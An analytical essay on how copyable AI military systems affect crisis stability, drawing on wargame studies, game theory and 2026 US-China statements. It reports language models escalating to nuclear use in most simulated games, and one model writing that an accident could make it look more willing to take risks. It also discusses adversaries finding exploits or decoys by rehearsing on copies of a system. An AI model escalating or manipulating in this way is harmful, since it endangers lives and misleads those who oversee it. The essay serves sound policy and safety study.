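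In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons aimed at forces on the battlefield. The percentages below are out of the 14 times each model played, counting both sides of its game against itself. Wins exclude that game.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
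| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini chose it once. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

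The rules probably explain part of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. The briefings also described one of the leaders as dangerously willing to take risks. A real leader who uses nuclear weapons may lose cities, which matters more than a score. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result, and that newer models may behave differently from these three, all of which now have successors.

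GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline, and this matters most for rehearsal. In open-ended games it held back, and its opponents learned to expect that. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat might be a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

Claude had only a record of GPT-5.2's earlier moves. With a copy, it could have replayed the final turns many times and seen how GPT-5.2 behaved as the deadline approached. But this would have helped only if the rehearsal included the deadline. Someone who had practised for months against GPT-5.2 in open-ended games would have become more confident in a wrong prediction of how it would behave under a deadline.

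Neither RAND nor Payne tested an opponent who could rehearse against a copy. Even when a model played against itself, it could not try a move, see the reply and start again. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that varied how much experienced national security staff knew about a rival's use of AI. A player who knows that a rival uses AI has far less to work with than one who can practise on the rival's software. Claims about how rehearsal would affect a crisis therefore rest on argument.

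### Pressing just below the threshold

Suppose an autonomous coastal defence system fires on any unidentified aircraft that comes within 20 kilometres. An opponent with a copy of the system can find that distance in private and then fly at 21 kilometres every day. Without a copy, the opponent has to find it by flying closer in stages, risking a response each time. If they think every threshold between 15 and 25 kilometres is equally likely, they would expect a first flight at 21 kilometres to have a 40% chance of drawing fire.

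Knowing what triggers a system could also prevent a war, because a pilot who knows where the line is will not cross it by accident. A known threshold is therefore better than an unknown one at deterring actions that would cross it, but worse at deterring actions just short of it. That may be a good tradeoff if the operator cares most about stopping an invasion, but it is a bad one if the rival plans to gain ground in steps too small to trigger a response.

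Studying a copy of the software also does not show how the people who command it will react. In RAND's wargame, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft may have looked safe to China because they killed nobody, but the US and Japan responded by sinking a crewed submarine. An opponent who had found from a copy that the other side's software ignored such losses would have learned nothing about the decision to sink the submarine.

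A third party could use a copy of one state's system to start a fight between that state and another. An armed group, for example, might practise on the copy until it found a decoy or a radio signal that made the real system fire on the other state's forces. If the system used an open-weight model, the group would not have to steal the model. The state under fire would have little reason to believe that someone else had caused the attack.

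Accidents happened in 86% of Payne's games and posed a similar problem, because the other side saw the action but not the mistake behind it. In some games, the model that had suffered the accident wrote that it could use the mistake to appear more willing to take risks. If a third party tricked a state's system, the state might likewise prefer looking reckless to admitting the fault.

### An exploit that loses value while its owner waits

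An attack developed on a copy may stop working at the operator's next update. Suppose one has a 90% chance of success today, and each month there is a 15% chance that an update makes it useless. Then:

**chance of success after n months = 0.9 × 0.85ⁿ**

That gives 77% after one month, 55% after three and 34% after six. The opponent may not know whether an update has fixed the fault, and testing the real system could reveal the attack.

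An exploit that may become less likely to work gives the opponent a reason to use it early. In an invented example, the opponent values continued peace at 1, a war that opens with a successful exploit at 0.6, and a war in which the exploit fails at 0.2. If the exploit has a 90% chance of working now, attacking now is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. If that chance never changed, waiting would never be worse, because a later war would also be worth 0.56 and there might be no war at all.

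Because an update could end the exploit in any month, a war in six months is worth about 0.34 to the opponent. Attacking now becomes the better choice if the opponent thinks the chance of war by then is above 66%. A crisis that already looks likely to end in war is therefore more dangerous when one side holds an exploit that may soon expire.

Faster updates make this worse in one way. If the opponent has a 30% chance of losing the exploit each month, the exploit has an 11% chance of working after six months, and the opponent should attack now if the chance of war is above 58%. Operators still have good reason to update often, because opponents will then have a working exploit less often. But an operator who announces a major update during a crisis tells any opponent with an exploit roughly how long they have left to use it.

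An opponent with many exploits has less reason to use them quickly. If it has five unrelated exploits, each with a 34% chance of still working after six months, there is an 87% chance that at least one still will. An opponent who regularly captures new drones can also keep looking for replacements. The pressure to act soon is greatest for an opponent with only one good exploit, or with several that a single update would fix.

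### Fear that the system is already compromised

The operator may also feel pressure to act early. In a RAND study by Geist and Lohn, available from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), many experts worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. An operator who suspects this during a crisis can keep relying on the system or switch it off, which may leave a gap in the defences. Attacking first may then seem better than waiting to find out under attack whether the system still works.

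An operator who fears that an opponent has found an exploit can't easily rule it out. The system's own confidence is not reliable evidence, since KataGo's network predicted wins in games it was losing to the ring attack. The operator can test the system again, but a test that finds nothing may have missed the fault. Knowing that a drone or a set of model weights has gone missing is enough to cause this fear, even if the opponent has no exploit.

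Tampering could occur at many points in an early-warning system. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would pass from sensors through automated processing and data links before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker another target.

Fast weapons leave states less time to check before they act. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020), Burgess Laird argues that a state facing machine-speed weapons may strike first for fear of having to strike second from a much weaker position. He also describes an imagined war in the Baltics in which NATO drone swarms attack Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO would consider this part of an ordinary campaign, but Russia might take it as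 the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, which depend on some of the same networks. An unexplained fault in such a network could raise the same fear even if no one had fired a shot.

### Fearon's two causes of war

One could also argue that readable systems would make war less likely. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would usually do better to settle their dispute beforehand and avoid the losses of war.

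Suppose States A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each. War would cost each state 0.1, and A would have a 60% chance of winning. A then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting.

One of Fearon's explanations for war is private information that states have reasons to misrepresent. If A knows its autonomous forces would win 80% of the time, it will insist on at least 0.7. If B thinks the chance is 50%, it will offer at most 0.6, and they may fight. If B could run A's systems in a simulator and see the 80%, it would concede up to 0.9.

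But B might use the same simulator to find an exploit that cuts A's chance to 40%. A therefore has good reason to hide its systems, as it would any capability that is easy to counter once known. A could instead reveal only the rules for when its weapons may fire and keep its target-recognition model secret. B would then learn about A's intentions but much less about how to beat A's forces.

Fearon's other main explanation is that states cannot always commit to keeping an agreement. One cause is a large advantage from striking first. If each state has an exploit that would let it win 80% of the time by attacking first, each expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from doing so. No division of the territory can give both 0.7, so any agreement would leave at least one side tempted to attack.

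Readable software could also make commitments more credible. State A might program its drones to stay behind a line unless B's forces cross it, and let B check the program. This is better than a verbal promise, but A could still replace the program the next day. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency among the ways to build trust between AI agents, but also warn about commitments that turn out to be rigid or mistaken. For example, if a rescue helicopter crossed the line, the drones might attack it as programmed and start a war.

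Copies could also reduce misunderstandings. Laird worries that a system built to exploit every tactical opening might treat an opponent's restraint as a chance to attack. An opponent with a copy could find this out beforehand and choose a way of pulling back that did not trigger an attack. The system's operator would have an interest in letting the opponent do so.

### Programs that read each other's code

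The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate where ordinary players would not. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, which in a crisis might look like this, with A's payoff first:

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A strikes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each do better by striking, whatever the other does. Both therefore strike and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

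Each side now hands its decision to a program that receives the text of the other side's program. Both submit the same program, which holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own and strikes otherwise. Both sides therefore hold back and get 3. If B submits a different program, A's program strikes and B gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, so this is an equilibrium.

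Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space in B's code would start a war. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld described a program that simulates the other program instead. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program in the chain copies the result. Against this program, one that always strikes gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

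In these results, cooperation is possible because each program has an exact copy of the other. Unlike KataGo or a captured drone, each program reads its opponent and bases its response on what it reads. If only B can read, and A's program holds back no matter what B does, B strikes and gets a payoff of 5.

Two identical systems can still escalate against each other. In Payne's experiment, Claude playing against itself crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. GPT-5.2 playing against itself went all 40 turns of one game without using a nuclear weapon. Neither side in these games could inspect the other's program, and neither side's choice was made to depend on whether the two programs matched.

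Real crises also lack a table of payoffs. States disagree about what counts as holding back, and a reader cannot tell from a large learned model's code what the model will do. Simulation can show how it behaves, but only in the situations that someone thinks to simulate.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

A state may also gain from being hard to predict. A nuclear power can hardly convince another that it would deliberately start a war that would destroy both. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that it can still threaten to raise the risk of such a war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two climbers tied together in *Out of the Loop*. If one climber threatens to jump, the other will not believe it. But if that climber moves closer to the edge, either could slip, and the other may give in.

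This kind of threat can work even against an opponent who can read the system's code, provided the risk comes from a genuine random draw. Without one, the opponent could work out exactly how far they can go before the system escalates. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of escalating on each day that a blockade continues. An opponent who has read the code knows the 5% but not the day, as with the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. The chance of escalation within ten days is about 40%, and the operator has to accept that risk as well as the opponent.

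Automation can also make a threat more believable by taking the decision away from someone who might lose their nerve. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion, such as radiation and shock waves. If it detected these and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

Schwartz and Horowitz compared vague nuclear threats with explicit ones, some of them automated, in survey experiments with British Members of Parliament and two samples of the public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. All three surveys gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than other explicit threats.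 Members of the public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the MPs did not.

These are answers to a questionnaire, and people might act differently in a real crisis. The respondents also had to accept without proof that the system was automated. A rival with a copy could check whether the system would launch, which would make a true threat stronger and expose a bluff. The rival could also use the copy to look for a way to keep the system from detecting an attack, and a third party could use one to look for a way to trigger a launch.

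### Proving which program is in the field

Both the bargaining argument and program equilibrium assume that the program shown is the one that will decide. An operator could publish a hash of the software, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. Inspectors could then have a drone's computer report the hash of the software it is running. But the operator built the computer and could make it report the published hash while running something else.

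Even if inspectors insisted on a chip that both sides trust, they would see only the units the operator showed them, and only on the day of the visit. Operators can replace a drone's model remotely within hours. They also would not show inspectors their reserve modes.

Full inspection would also give the rival an exact copy to rehearse against. Cryptographic methods can prove that an answer came from a particular program without revealing the program. Such a proof could show that the rule about when to fire had not changed, but producing it takes far more computing than running the program, which makes it impractical for a large model on a small drone. It would be easier to produce for a short piece of ordinary code that keeps the model within limits. For now, states could probably verify a few simple rules on a few inspected weapons, which is much less than the theory assumes.

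### Human decisions, incident channels and nuclear command

The most common proposal is to leave the decision to use force to a person. This protects against a third party's decoy, since the person may notice that an attack makes no political sense. It also leaves the opponent with less to rehearse against, because the opponent can't copy the person. The opponent could use a language model to stand in for a foreign leader, but it would probably be a poor substitute. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

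A person who sees only what the system reports can still approve an attack that an opponent has engineered. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation similarly argues that people who cannot understand the basis of a machine's advice can only follow it. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, reports that Chinese and American scholars both fear combat could become too fast for people to control. Missile defence already leaves little time for human approval when a missile is seconds away. Requiring approval is easier for attacks, where a delay usually does less harm.

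A channel for reporting incidents would help after an accident or a provocation. The operator could say that a drone had fired by mistake and that no further attack was coming. A state that had attacked on purpose would say the same, so the message needs evidence, such as the drone's records. Sharing those records could reveal the fault to the rival. The operator might accept that risk to stop a war, especially if it could update the software soon after. The channel would not help in the first minutes if the operator had not noticed that anything went wrong.

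Some precautions do not need the other side's consent. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game about safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution. The expert players concluded that the US and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused them or accepted and then broke them, because the rules would still reduce the risk of accidents and unwanted escalation.

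States could also agree not to tamper with each other's nuclear command and warning systems. Each has a selfish reason to keep this promise, because a rival whose warning system works is less likely to launch by mistake. Compliance would be hard to check, because someone who breaks into a network to spy can often use the same access to sabotage it, and a state that finds an intruder will not know which the intruder intended. An agreement could forbid breaking into the real system, but nobody could detect a rival rehearsing on a copy in its own laboratory. States can make the promise more useful by keeping nuclear systems separate from conventional ones, so that an attack on an air-defence network does not also blind the leaders who control nuclear weapons.

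### What the United States and China said in autumn 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' summaries of the meeting included this.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council described the same two agreements but called the subject AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

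On 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

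According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said during the September visit that AI must develop under human control. This remark is too broad to settle whether a person must approve each use of force.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. One part of Bessent's statement covers any military decision, while the other covers only major actions. A patrol drone firing on an aircraft near a disputed island might not count as a major action, but it could easily start a crisis.
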